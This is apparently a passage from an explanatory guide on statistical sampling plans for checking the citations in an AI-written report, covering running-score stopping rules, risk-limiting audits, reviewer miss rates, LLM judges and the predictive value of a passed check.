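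In accounts, weighted sampling has another advantage, because large items tend to be wrong more often. The panel reports on 55 sets of customer debts, chosen because they contained many errors. The median error rate was 2.4 percent when researchers counted debts and 4.0 percent when they counted dollars. Important claims in an AI-written report may not follow the same pattern.

Checkers who find selection by points awkward can get a similar sample by stratifying. They would check all eight 20-point pairs, 34 of the 5-point pairs and 17 of the 1-point pairs. Cohen and Naus recommend a similar plan for insurance claims, with larger samples from the expensive groups and a full check of the very largest claims. This sample is easier to draw, but the checkers must combine the results from the groups, and the usual formulas for this rely on the bell curve.

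Uniform sampling is better when the checkers want to know how often a system makes mistakes, or when readers may use any claim on its own, as in a reference work. It is also better when nobody can justify the weights. If all the weights are nearly equal, the two methods select almost the same sample, and the uniform bound is slightly tighter because it accounts for the length of the list.

The head teachers said they would stop trusting the tutoring report if more than about 30 background pairs were wrong, whatever those pairs were about. A clean weighted sample can't rule that out, since 31 wrong pairs of 1 point each would be well within the 50-point limit. Before choosing the weighted plan, the checkers should ask the head teachers whether they care more about the number of errors or the harm the errors could do. If the head teachers care more about the number, the uniform sample of 60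 is the right one.

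## Stopping early or extending the sample

In every plan so far, the checkers choose the sample size before they open the first source. This is hard to stick to, because someone who finds one error in a report that otherwise seems good will want to check a few more pairs in case the error was bad luck.

Suppose a checker starts with the plan for a list of 400 that takes 55 checks and allows no errors. One pair turns out to be wrong, so the checker adds 30 more, because 85 checks would have been enough under the plan that allows one error. If another wrong pair turns up, the checker adds 27 and switches to the plan that takes 112 checks and allows two. Each plan has a risk of incorrect acceptance of at most 5 percent for someone who chooses it at the start. But if 20 of the 400 pairs are wrong, the checker who moves from one to the next has these chances of accepting the report:

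| When the checker accepts | Chance |
|---|---|
| After 55 checks, with no errors | 4.8% |
| After 85 checks, with one error | 2.7% |
| After 112 checks, with two errors | 1.9% |
| Total | 9.4% |

The checker would report a risk of 5 percent, but the actual risk would be nearly twice that. If exactly 5 percent of the pairs in a very long list were wrong, someone who kept extending the sample like this would eventually accept the list. Statisticians call this optional stopping.

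### A running score

The remedy is a score that the checkers update after every pair and can act on at any time. *Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (Hendriks, 2021) develops such a score for auditors, called a test martingale, and explains it as a series of bets. The checker starts with $1 and, before each check, stakes part of the money on the pair being sound. The odds are fair if 5 percent of the pairs are wrong, so each dollar staked returns 1/0.95, or about $1.05, if the pair is sound and nothing if it is wrong. If the error rate is 5 percent or more, the checker can't expect to make money, so a large gain is evidence that the rate is below 5 percent.

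If the checker stakes 80 percent of the money each time, a sound pair multiplies it by

0.2 + 0.8/0.95 = 1.042

and a wrong pair multiplies it by 0.2, the part held back. At an error rate of exactly 5 percent, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2, which is 1.

The checker accepts the report when the money reaches $20, because in a fair or unfavourable game the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5 percent, however long the checker continues and however often they look at the score. If players stop betting when they reach $20, they still end up with at most $1 on average, the amount they started with. If more than one player in 20 reached $20, their money alone would push the average above $1. This limit is called Ville's inequality, after the mathematician who published it in 1939.

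At a stake of 0.8, it takes 73 clean checks to reach 20. An error costs about as much as 39 clean checks gain, so a checker who finds one needs 113 checks in total. The table compares this with a lower stake and with fixed plans:

| Errors in the sample | Fixed plan, chosen in advance | Running score, stake 0.8 | Running score, stake 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 | 97 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 | 127 |
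| 2 | 124 | 153 | 158 |

Checkers using the running score can move down the column as errors appear, whereas a fixed plan requires them to choose one row before they start.

Hendriks (2018), in an earlier version of *Test Martingales for bounded random variables*, shows where the extra checks come from. If the checker stakes everything each time, the score reaches 20 after 59 clean checks, as in the fixed plan, but a single error reduces it permanently to zero. A stake of 0.8 requires 14 more checks because the checker holds some money back, which keeps an error from reducing the score to zero.

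The best stake depends on how many errors the checker expects. For items that are either right or wrong, it is the tolerable rate minus the expected rate, divided by the tolerable rate. With a tolerable rate of 5 percent, the best stake is 0.8 for an expected rate of 1 percent and 0.6 for 2 percent. Hendriks simulated 1,000 audits at each of several stakes with a true error rate of 2 percent. The score took an average of 246 checks to reach 20 at a stake of 0.6 and 358 at 0.8, and the number varied far more between audits at the higher stake. The AICPA's table gives a sample size of 162 for the same case, but Hendriks points out that an auditor using it would pass the accounts only about half the time. An auditor using the running score would eventually pass them every time, if able to keep checking.

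The checker must set each stake before opening the source. They can change the stake between checks based on earlier results, but they must continue with the money they have left. Restarting at $1 after a bad run would bring back the original problem.

The score also works for weighted samples that record partial errors. If the checkers draw points one at a time with a stake of 0.8, a half-wrong pair multiplies the score by 0.62. They would need 86 selections in total to accept a report with one such pair, compared with 78 under a fixed plan that allows for it from the start.

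All these figures assume draws with replacement, so the same pair can come up twice. If the checkers draw different pairs from the list of 400, they recalculate the odds before each draw, using the error rate the remaining pairs would have if 20 of the original 400 were wrong. At a stake of 0.8, they need 67 clean checks, or about 102 checks if one of them finds an error.

A report with too many errors may never reach a score of 20, so the checkers also need a rule for giving up. Hendriks shows that if the score falls to 1/20 at a stake of 0.8, the checkers have equally strong evidence that the error rate is above 1 percent. Three errors in the first 47 checks are enough to bring the score that low. The report might still be within the 5 percent limit, but it has more errors than the checkers hoped, and confirming that it passes would probably take a very long time.

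### Elections and the full count

Election officials who check machine counts against paper ballots also have to decide when to stop sampling. Hall and colleagues describe four audits in California in 2008 that were, to their knowledge, the first to limit the risk of certifying the wrong winner. About half the American states already required a hand count of some ballots after an election. But the laws mostly specified the size of the first sample, which Hall and colleagues say matters less than a sound rule for deciding whether to stop or count more.

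Earlier statistical methods calculated how many ballots officials had to count to have a high chance of finding at least one error if the announced result was wrong. But people and machines sometimes read a hand-marked ballot differently, so almost any sizeable sample will contain a discrepancy. These methods can limit the risk of accepting a wrong result only if officials count every ballot as soon as a discrepancy appears. The plan that allows no errors in 60 pairs has the same drawback.

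In a risk-limiting audit, officials count a random sample of ballots and ask whether they would probably have found more errors if the announced result were wrong. They stop if the evidence for the result is strong. Otherwise they enlarge the sample and assess it again, if necessary until they have counted every ballot. If the announced winner is wrong, the audit has a high, predetermined chance of ending in a full count, which shows who really won. The size of the first sample affects the amount of work but not the risk of accepting a wrong result.

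The audit continues unless there is a good reason to stop. Running out of time is never a reason to accept a report, so in the tutoring example, if nobody has time to check the other 340 pairs, the checkers withhold their acceptance.

Hall and colleagues concluded that their methods were still too complicated for routine large-scale use. One serious obstacle was getting usable data out of commercial election software. People checking an AI-written report already have a numbered list of pairs, and a spreadsheet can keep the running score.

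### Estimating the amount of error

Shekhar and colleagues extended the idea to accounts, in work partly funded by PricewaterhouseCoopers. Their risk-limiting financial audit estimates the share of the total money that is misstated and stops sampling when the estimate is precise enough, for example when the 95 percent confidence interval is at most 5 percentage points wide.

The method makes a separate series of bets against each possible value of that share. The auditor rules out a value, such as 12 percent, once the bets against it have multiplied their starting money by 20. The remaining values form the interval, which the auditor updates after every check. There is at least a 95 percent chance that all these intervals contain the true value, so the auditor may stop after any check. Statisticians call this series of intervals a confidence sequence.

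The auditor selects transactions by value, without repeats. The method also uses the fact that the misstated amount can't be smaller than what the auditor has already found, or larger than that plus all the money still unchecked.

In simulations with a target width of 5 points, an auditor who selected transactions with equal chances and without these limits always had to check every transaction before stopping. Selecting by value had the largest advantage when a few large transactions held most of the money.

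If an AI system scores how likely each item is to be wrong, checkers can use the scores to adjust the estimated error rate as well as to select the sample. If the sampled items happen to have higher scores than the average item, the sample probably overstates the error rate, so the method lowers the estimate. These adjustments average out to zero over all the samples the checkers might have drawn, even if the scores are worthless. The method also uses earlier checks to estimate how closely the scores track real errors, and makes smaller adjustments when the match is poor.

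The researchers tested this on samples of 250 house sales from King County, Washington, with artificial errors added to the prices. They used two prediction models, whose scores correlated with the true errors at about 0.71 and 0.82. Both models reduced the number of checks, and the more accurate one reduced it further. In another simulation, with 200 transactions, the reduction shrank as the scores became less accurate.

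Using the predictions to choose which items to check works well only if there is a known limit on how wrong they can be. In the simulation, every prediction was within 10 percent of the actual error, but nobody is likely to have such a guarantee for a judge model.

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, compared these methods with their own, called ATLAS, on data in which experts had already corrected the labels. One dataset contains 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, and another, CleanCoNLL, consists of text with the names labelled. The goal was to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points with about 95 percent confidence. Over 100 runs, the median numbers of checks were:

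| Method | Kenya | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 603 | 281 |
| ATLAS with random selection | 814 | 293 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, predictions adjust the estimate | 2,016 | 233 |
| Older confidence sequence without predictions | 4,021 | 435 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, predictions guide selection | over 5,000 | 1,575 |

ATLAS groups similar records, predicts each group's errors from the checks so far, and concentrates checks on large groups whose error rates are uncertain. Every record still has some chance of being selected. On the Kenyan data, using predictions to adjust the estimate took about half as many checks as the older method, whereas using them to guide selection took more. The adjustment method had the lowest median number of checks on CleanCoNLL, but about a quarter of its runs had not finished after 5,000 checks, while every ATLAS run finished. The researchers were testing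 their own method, and they treated the experts' labels as correct.

They also tried a statistical model that needs fewer checks but lacks the guarantee at every step. It took a median of 250 checks to estimate a biodiversity score for the Kenyan data to within 5 percent. The model's interval contained the true score at the stopping point in 96 of 100 runs, but it contained the true score at every step in only 71. Someone who chose for themselves when to stop could therefore have stopped while the interval was wrong.

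Even the best of these methods needs hundreds of checks to estimate the error rate closely. With 60 checks, checkers can only test whether the rate is below a limit.

### Fitting the plan to the budget

For the list of 400 pairs and a limit of 20 errors, the checkers have these options, all with a risk of incorrect acceptance of at most 5 percent:

| Plan | Checks if none are wrong | Checks to accept with one error |
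|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no errors allowed | 55 | Cannot accept |
| Fixed, one error allowed | 85 | 85 |
| Two stages, set in advance | 60 | 97 |
| Running score, stake 0.9 | 60 | About 104 |
| Running score, stake 0.8 | 67 | About 102 |

If the checkers can never do more than 60 checks, they should use the fixed plan that allows no errors. A running score with a stake of 0.8 would reach only about 15 after 60 clean checks, so they could not accept a report even if it passed every check.

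The two-stage plan is better if the checkers can get more time. They check 60 pairs and accept the report if all of them pass. If exactly one is wrong, they check 37 more and accept the report only if all of those pass. When 20 of the 400 pairs are wrong, the chance of accepting the report is 3.6 percent at the first stage and 1.4 percent at the second, or just under 5 percent in total. For a good report with eight wrong pairs, the second stage raises the chance of acceptance from 27 to 44 percent. The checkers should confirm before they start that they can get the extra nine hours, though such a report would need them only about 39 percent of the time.

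The running score suits work without a fixed end, such as when volunteers check a few pairs each week or a client may pay for more checks after seeing the first results. With a stake of 0.9, it accepts after 60 clean checks, as the two-stage plan does, but the checkers don't have to decide in advance how many more checks they would do after an error. Several people can work at once if they fix the stakes for a batch of, for example, ten pairs and update the score when the batch is complete. They may do a few more checks than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

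Under any of these plans, the checkers can save time on bad reports by checking the sampled pairs in random order and stopping as soon as acceptance is impossible. This can't increase the risk of incorrect acceptance. If 23 percent of the pairs are wrong, as in the best reports PwC measured, the first ten checks have about a 93 percent chance of including an error. Under the fixed plan that allows no errors, the checkers could then stop and keep the other 50 checks for a corrected version. They shouldn't quote an error rate from a sample that ended this way, because stopping at a first error on the third check, for example, would give a rate of 33 percent. If the report's authors need a fair estimate of how much to fix, the checkers should finish all 60.

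## Checking the sampled items with people and with models

The sample sizes so far all depend on the checker recognising the error in every wrong pair they open. But a checker may skim a long source, misread a table or accept a passage that almost supports the claim. Each missed error makes the sample appear to contain fewer errors than it does.

### Allowing for missed errors

Suppose a checker misses 30 percent of the errors in the pairs they check, and misses them at random. If a share p of a very long list is wrong, each check has a probability of 0.7p of revealing an error. The chance that n checks reveal none is

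(1 − 0.7p)^n

For this to be at most 0.05 when p is 5 percent, the checker needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.035) = 84.1

So the plan takes 85 checks, compared with 59 for a checker who misses nothing. The table shows other miss rates, along with their effect on the tutoring report:

| Errors the checker misses | Checks needed, very long list | Chance that 60 checks reveal none of 20 wrong pairs in 400 |
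|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 3.6% |
| 10% | 66 | 5.1% |
| 20% | 74 | 7.4% |
| 30% | 85 | 10.5% |
| 50% | 119 | 20.7% |

If the checkers miss just 10 percent of errors, the tutoring plan's risk rises above 5 percent. If they miss 30 percent, they would need 79 checks from the list of 400 instead of 55, and 60 clean checks would leave an upper bound of 26 wrong pairs instead of 18. Projections also need adjusting. Three recorded errors in 60 checks suggest an error rate of 5 percent, or 20 wrong pairs among the 400, but if the checker misses 30 percent of errors, the best estimate is 0.05/0.7, or 7.1 percent, which is about 29 wrong pairs.

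A larger sample makes up only for errors that a checker misses at random. A checker who never notices dropped qualifications would miss every one, even after reading all 400 sources.

Checkers' misses are unlikely to be random, because the errors that are hardest to see are also the most likely to survive until the check. Suppose a draft has 40 wrong pairs, 20 obvious and 20 subtle. The system reviews its own draft and corrects 18 of the obvious errors but only 6 of the subtle ones, leaving 2 obvious and 14 subtle. A checker who misses 5 percent of obvious errors and 50 percent of subtle ones would have missed about 28 percent of the errors in the original draft, but will miss about 44 percent of those that remain. A checker who measures their miss rate on typical mistakes will therefore probably underestimate it, even if nothing has shaped the errors to persuade them.

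A second checker helps, but less than it would if the two people's misses were independent. If two people each miss 30 percent of errors independently, both will miss the same 9 percent. But if half the errors are obvious, and each person misses 5 percent of those and 55 percent of the rest, each still misses 30 percent overall, and the share missed by both rises to about 15 percent. Having the second person read all 60 sampled pairs would take 15 extra hours. A second reading is more useful for the 20 key pairs, because an error in any of them could change the recommendation.

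### How far people agree

The PCAOB assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible. That may be realistic when comparing an invoice with a ledger, but people often disagree about whether a source supports a claim.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, a study by Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu presented at the Peer Review Congress, used a public set of medical citations that people had labelled as accurate or inaccurate. It reports the labellers' agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.96 for which text a citation belonged to, but only 0.31 for whether the citation was accurate.

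To see how low 0.31 is, suppose two checkers each mark 25 percent of citations as wrong, the error rate that Sarol and colleagues quote for medical journals. They would agree on 62.5 percent of citations by chance. A kappa of 0.31 means that they agree on about 74 percent. When the first checker marked a citation as wrong, the second would agree only about half the time.

When checkers disagree this much, the result of a sample may depend on who checked it. The written rules for partial support should reduce the disagreement. Two people can also score some of the pairs separately, and a third can settle the cases where they differ. If nobody can settle a pair, the checkers should see whether counting it as an error would change their decision, and report it if so.

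Doctors agreed more often in a study of SourceCheckup, a system that uses a judge model to check the sources cited for medical statements. Wu, Wu and colleagues applied it to about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). Depending on the model, 50 to 90 percent of responses contained something their sources did not fully support.

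*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), a preprint, compared its judge model, an adapted GPT-4, with doctors. The model agreed with the doctors' consensus on 88.0 percent of 284 pairs, while the doctors agreed with each other 85.2 percent of the time on average. For the published version, the trade site Everything PR News gives figures of 88.7 and 86.1 percent on 400 pairs. In *Generating Medical Errors*, an article for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the researchers called the model "surprisingly reliable" and suggested that models could do such evaluations without expensive human experts.

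The comparison favours the model, because a consensus is more accurate than a single doctor. Suppose three doctors each judge 92 percent of pairs correctly and err independently. Any two of them will agree on 85 percent of pairs, about the rate in the study. Their majority verdict will be correct 98 percent of the time, and a fourth, equally accurate doctor will agree with it on about 90 percent of pairs. A model that agrees with it on 88 percent may therefore be slightly worse than a typical doctor. Such a model would still be useful, but its agreement rate doesn't show that it can replace the doctors.

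An overall agreement rate also combines two kinds of mistake, rejecting supported pairs and accepting unsupported ones. If 12 percent of the pairs in a test are unsupported, a judge that approves everything will be right 88 percent of the time without catching any unsupported pairs. Checkers need to know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

### Sources that nobody can open

Under paragraph .25 of AS 2315, whether an unreadable source matters depends on the sampling plan and the errors already found. If the sample already contains three errors, the tutoring report fails whatever the unreadable source contains, so nobody has to track it down. Under the plan that allows one error in 85 checks, the checkers could leave one source unread if the other 84 pairs were sound. Under the plan that allows no errors, counting one unreadable source as an error would make an otherwise acceptable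 report fail.

In that case the checkers have to find the evidence another way, and if they can't, they should count the pair as an error. The PCAOB ordinarily requires this in tests of controls, where a missing document counts as a failure to follow the procedure.

Auditors also have to ask why they couldn't examine an item, since the reason may affect their assessment of fraud or of the managers' integrity. One paywalled journal article shows little about the report. But if six sources in the costs chapter can't be found, even in archives, the system may have invented them, so the checkers should look up every reference in that chapter.

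Finding unreadable sources before drawing the sample saves time. Software can try to fetch all 400, and someone can then look for those it couldn't read. If 25 are still unavailable, the checkers can list them separately and sample from the other 375, but their conclusion will cover only those 375. The checkers can't ignore the 25, because if all of them were wrong, they alone would exceed the limit of 20. Whoever wrote the report would have to supply the missing sources or cite others.

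### Checking everything with a model

A judge model can read 400 sources in less time than a person takes to read a few. Speed like this is a good reason not to sample for mechanical checks, which compare a citation with a record. A program can look up every title in a catalogue and search every source for the words in quotation marks.

Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations in a clinical AI tool's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not assess whether the references supported the tool's medical claims.

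Results from legal citations show how success depends on the type of check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, describe a test of 1,300 legal excerpts with five kinds of planted error. They gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and the web, and it caught these shares:

| Error | Caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
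| The reference leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the legal point | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The first two need only a database lookup. Finding a wrong page number is harder because free databases often leave out the official page numbers, which left the model with nothing to compare. The 84 percent comes from errors that Liu and colleagues planted, and the subtle mistakes that survive in a real document may be harder to catch.

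Judging whether a source supports a claim is more difficult. Sarol and colleagues tested two ways of using a model to find inaccurate medical citations. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 55 of 220 errors when given the whole cited article, and 113 when software first picked out the five most relevant sentences. Overall accuracy was 69 percent both times, so the second method must also have rejected more sound citations. These are older models, and the people who labeled the citations often disagreed, so some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable differences of opinion. Still, someone who relied on the second method alone would have accepted 107 of the errors.

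Giving a judge too little of the source can cause false alarms, because the supporting passage may be in the part left out. In the PwC measurements, the judge was given only 5,000 characters of each page, roughly two printed pages, when it decided whether the page was about the right topic. Onweller and colleagues mention no such limit for the separate test of whether the page supported the facts, so the limit may not explain the low scores for factual support. If it did apply there, some of those failures could be false alarms, since the judge had to fail any claim whose support was absent from the text it was given. Checkers who use a judge should record how much of each source it was given.

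Running the judge on every pair removes sampling risk but not the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses a certain kind of error, it will miss that kind across all 400 pairs.

### Correcting the judge's count

People can measure a judge's mistakes on a sample and use the result to correct its count. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, set out the method with four quantities:

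- θ is the share of pairs that are really sound.
- q is the share that the judge accepts.
- s is the share of sound pairs that it accepts.
- a is the share of wrong pairs that it accepts.

The judge accepts some sound pairs and some wrong ones, so q = sθ + a(1 − θ). Rearranging gives

θ = (q − a) / (s − a)

Suppose the judge reads the 400 background pairs and accepts 354, so q is 0.885. On pairs that people had already checked, it accepted 95 percent of the sound ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Then θ = (0.885 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.90, so about 40 pairs are wrong:

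| | Sound | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 342 | 12 | 354 |
| Judge rejects | 18 | 28 | 46 |
| Total | 360 | 40 | 400 |

The judge's 46 rejections are close to the true total of 40 errors only because its false alarms and misses nearly cancel out.

The correction is sensitive to small mistakes in s and a. If the judge really accepts 90 percent of sound pairs instead of 95, the same 354 acceptances imply only ten wrong pairs, which would put the report well within its limit of 20. The checkers therefore need good estimates of both rates, and these take human checks. If they estimate s from n₁ sound pairs and a from n₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected share is roughly

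[θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²a(1 − a)/n₀] / (s − a)²

Sixty randomly chosen pairs would contain about 54 sound ones and six wrong ones. The formula then gives a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of about 20 pairs. The judge makes the estimate worse in this example, because projecting from the same 60 human verdicts alone would give a standard error of about 15 pairs.

The correction also assumes that the human verdicts are right. If people miss the same subtle errors as the judge, the judge will seem better than it is. Choi and colleagues show how to adjust for human mistakes when their frequency has been measured on carefully adjudicated cases. If the reliability of the people is unknown, one verdict per item generally isn't enough to determine the true rate without further assumptions.

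### When a judge saves human work

Choi and colleagues tested how often this kind of correction needs fewer human labels than direct checking. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions with known answers: MMLU-Pro, which is text only, and MMMU-Pro, which includes images. On each set, eight models judged one another's answers, giving 56 combinations of judge and judged model. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six combinations on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro.

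An accurate judge does not always reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 answered about 81 percent of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. The correction depends on the gap between s and a, which is small when a judge accepts too many wrong answers.

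Even these results are optimistic, because they assume unlimited free verdicts from the judge and an ideal mix of right and wrong answers for measuring its mistakes. Nobody could assemble that mix without checking extra answers first. When Choi and colleagues included the cost of running the judge, each of the six favourable combinations paid off only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55. A fifteen-minute check at $30 an hour costs $7.50, which is above the threshold for five of the six. But answering exam questions differs from reading a source, and a judge given the relevant passage might do better.

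The checkers want to know whether the error rate is below a limit, which is slightly different from estimating the rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. People label a small set of items to measure how often the model judge flags wrong items and how often it flags sound ones. The test uses these two rates to convert the limit on errors into a limit on the share of items flagged, then lowers that limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge. The system passes if the judge flags a smaller share of items than the lowered limit.

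With the judge above and a limit of 5 percent, a report exactly at the limit would have

0.05 + (0.70 − 0.05) × 0.05 = 8.25 percent

of its pairs flagged, or 33 of the 400. If the checkers had measured the judge on 60 pairs, three of them wrong, the allowance for uncertainty would lower the pass mark to about 11 flags. But this judge flags 5 percent of sound pairs, so even a flawless report would get about 20 flags and would almost certainly fail. The checkers would need nearly 280 human checks to raise the pass mark to 20. With no judge at all, 55 human checks are enough to accept a flawless report. These are rough figures, because the method relies on the bell curve, and Feng and colleagues warn that this loses precision with rare failures and very small calibration sets.

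The method works better when the limit is looser and the judge is good. In one of their simulations, with a limit of 25 percent, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs, the test passed good systems more often with a capable judge than with the 100 labels alone. For a report with 2 percent of pairs wrong and a limit of 5 percent, a judge that catches 95 percent of errors meets their condition for being helpful if it flags 1 percent of sound pairs, but not if it flags 2 percent. They also found a large gap between their method and an ideal version that uses the judge's exact error rates, which means that much of the judge's benefit is lost because those rates have to be estimated.

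A more efficient approach uses the human verdicts directly in the result. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), an LLM judge rates every item and people rate a random subsample. The judge's ratings stand in for the missing human ones, and the differences between the judge's and people's ratings in the subsample are used to correct the total. A poor judge doesn't make the result invalid, just as poor scores don't invalidate the estimates that Shekhar and colleagues adjusted with them.

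The number of human ratings a judge saves depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings can predict. If a study would need n* human ratings without a judge, it needs at least n*(1 − R²) with one, however many items the judge rates. In an example from Kim, a study needs the precision of 200 human ratings and R² is 0.70. With 2,000 model ratings, it needs 65 human ratings, and more model ratings could not reduce that below 60. For the judge of the tutoring report, R² is about 0.37, so at best 40 human checks could estimate the error rate as precisely as 60 without the judge. But the checkers would need an earlier study to know R², and when errors are rare the usual margins of error are unreliable, as they are for samples without a judge.

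### Sampling what the judge accepted

The checkers can also use the judge to find errors and then test the items it didn't flag. Lawyers do something similar when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. They read a random sample of the documents the software marked irrelevant to see whether it missed any that matter.

For the tutoring report, the judge reads all 400 background pairs and rejects 46. The report's writers review those 46, because deleting them all would remove good evidence. They find that 18 are sound, and they cut or correct the other 28. The judge also reads any new pairs. The checkers then freeze the list again and use their 60 checks on pairs that the judge accepted.

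If the authors cut all 46, the list has 354 pairs. If a sample of 60 then contains no errors, the usual calculation gives an upper bound of 15 wrong pairs. This calculation doesn't require s or a, because the sample directly tests for errors the judge missed. A poor judge leaves more errors among the accepted pairs, so the sample is more likely to find one.

The judge's review also improves a report's chance of passing. Before the review, the report had 40 wrong pairs and about a 0.1 percent chance of passing a sample of 60. Afterwards it had 12 wrong pairs and a 10 percent chance. A report that starts with 20 wrong pairs would have six left, and its chance would rise from 3.6 to about 34 percent. Both corrected reports are within the limit, but they would still probably fail because the plan allows no errors in the sample.

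Checkers could also use a judge's confidence to stratify citation pairs. Choi and colleagues grouped answers similarly, by the answering model's stated confidence. Most models were overconfident, but this didn't bias the accuracy estimate because people checked a random sample from every group. When people checked 200 of GPT-5.5's answers in proportion to the size of each group, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points. Taking equal numbers from each group raised it to 4.6 points because too few checks went to the large groups. A plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence saved little work.

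Human checkers may find errors harder to spot in the accepted pile than in the original list. The judge has already missed the errors that remain there, so a miss rate measured on ordinary errors will probably be too low. The checkers should not see the judge's verdicts or explanations before they record their own. Someone can also mix a few rejected pairs into the 60, without counting them in the result, so that the checkers can't assume the judge accepted every pair.

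## What a clean sample says about one report and about many

Suppose all 20 key pairs and all 60 sampled pairs have passed. The head teachers could draw several conclusions from this:

- Fewer than 5 percent of the background pairs are wrong.
- The report contains no serious error.
- The system that wrote the report usually writes good ones.

The sample directly supports the conclusion about 5 percent, because its upper bound is 18 wrong pairs out of 400, or 4.5 percent. It is much weaker evidence that the report has no serious error, since one or two could easily be among the 340 unchecked pairs. It shows very little about the system, because all 60 pairs come from one report.

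### The chance that a report is sound after it passes

Serious errors include reversed findings and invented sources. Suppose half of all reports like this one have no serious errors among their 400 background pairs, and the other half have two. In a report with two, a sample of 60 pairs misses both 72 percent of the time.

Out of 1,000 reports, all 500 sound ones would pass, and so would about 361 of the 500 bad ones. Only 58 percent of the reports that passed would be sound, barely more than the 50 percent before 15 hours of checking.

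Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call this figure the predictive value of a pass. Let p be the share of reports that are sound and q the chance that a bad report passes. Sound reports that pass make up p of all reports, and bad reports that pass make up (1 − p)q, so the predictive value is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

For 60 clean checks from a list of 400, it depends heavily on how many errors a bad report has:

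| Wrong pairs in a bad report | Chance that it passes | Predictive value if p = 0.5 | Predictive value if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 3.6% | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The same 60 checks are therefore good evidence against 20 wrong pairs but poor evidence against two. Checkers seldom know how many errors a bad report would have. If a bad report were equally likely to have two errors or 20, q would average about 0.38, and the predictive value at even odds would be 0.73. About 95 percent of the bad reports that passed would have two errors.

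The share of sound reports may well be lower than half. *DealsFlow* (2026) describes a system that writes reports on start-up companies for a venture capital fund. Two analysts checked all 240 cited claims in 20 of its reports. The sources fully supported 84 percent of the claims and at least partly supported 93 percent, but 14 of the 20 reports needed a correction. If every correction counted as serious, p would be 0.3. That is probably too harsh, since nobody rated how serious the corrections were. But the analysts worked with the fund manager and were not independent of the system's developers. The reports also averaged only 12 cited claims, and a report with 400 pairs has many more places where an error could occur.

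### Why longer reports need more checks

Bańka and Chudziak tested their formula on documents they assembled from FEVEROUS, a public collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. Good documents contained only supported claims, and bad ones also contained one, two or five unsupported claims. Each document had 10 to 80 claims, and a simulated checker read three, five or ten of them. For each combination, the researchers built 1,000 good and 1,000 bad documents and simulated 20 checks of each.

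With five claims checked per document and two unsupported claims in each bad one, lengthening the documents from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of bad documents that passed from 22 to 88 percent and lowered the predictive value from 0.82 to 0.53. Results on FEVER, an older collection of the same kind, were almost identical.

Five checks of a ten-claim document leave five claims unchecked, and a bad document passes only if both errors are among them, which has a probability of 5/10 × 4/9, or 22 percent. With 80 claims, the probability is 75/80 × 74/79, or 88 percent. The 70 extra claims are all true, so the same five checks are less likely to reach an error. The overall pass rate also rose, from 61 to 94 percent. Someone who watched only the pass rate would have thought the documents were getting better.

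Dilution is much weaker when errors become more numerous as the document grows. With a fifth of the claims unsupported at every length, the predictive value fell only from 0.82 to 0.76. When the number of errors is fixed, though, the checks needed grow roughly in proportion to the document's length. With p = 0.5 and two errors in a bad document, the formula gives these requirements:

| Claims or pairs | Checks for a predictive value of 0.8 | Checks for a predictive value of 0.9 |
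|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 80 | 40 | 53 |
| 400 | 200 | 267 |

For the tutoring report, a predictive value of 0.8 would therefore take 50 hours of checking. Bańka and Chudziak suggest either increasing the number of checks with the number of claims or limiting the output's length. If the head teachers don't need the history chapter, and the two errors are elsewhere, cutting its 160 pairs raises the predictive value of 60 clean checks from 0.58 to 0.64. Dilution can happen without any intent to hide errors, but someone who wanted to hide them could exploit it.

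### When a pass is good enough

Whether 0.58 is high enough depends on what the head teachers stand to gain or lose. Let V be the gain from using a sound report and L the loss from using a bad one, both compared with not using the report at all. If PVP is the predictive value of a pass, the expected gain from accepting is

PVP × V − (1 − PVP) × L

Accepting a report gains money or breaks even on average when the predictive value is at least L / (V + L). Suppose a sound report would save the schools $20,000 (V), and a bad one would cost them $60,000 (L) on a programme that doesn't work. The threshold is then 60,000 / 80,000, or 0.75. Accepting the report at 0.58 would lose about $13,500 on average, even though it passed every check. The checkers would need 169 clean checks to reach 0.75, or 60 if they had good reason to think that 68 percent of such reports are sound.

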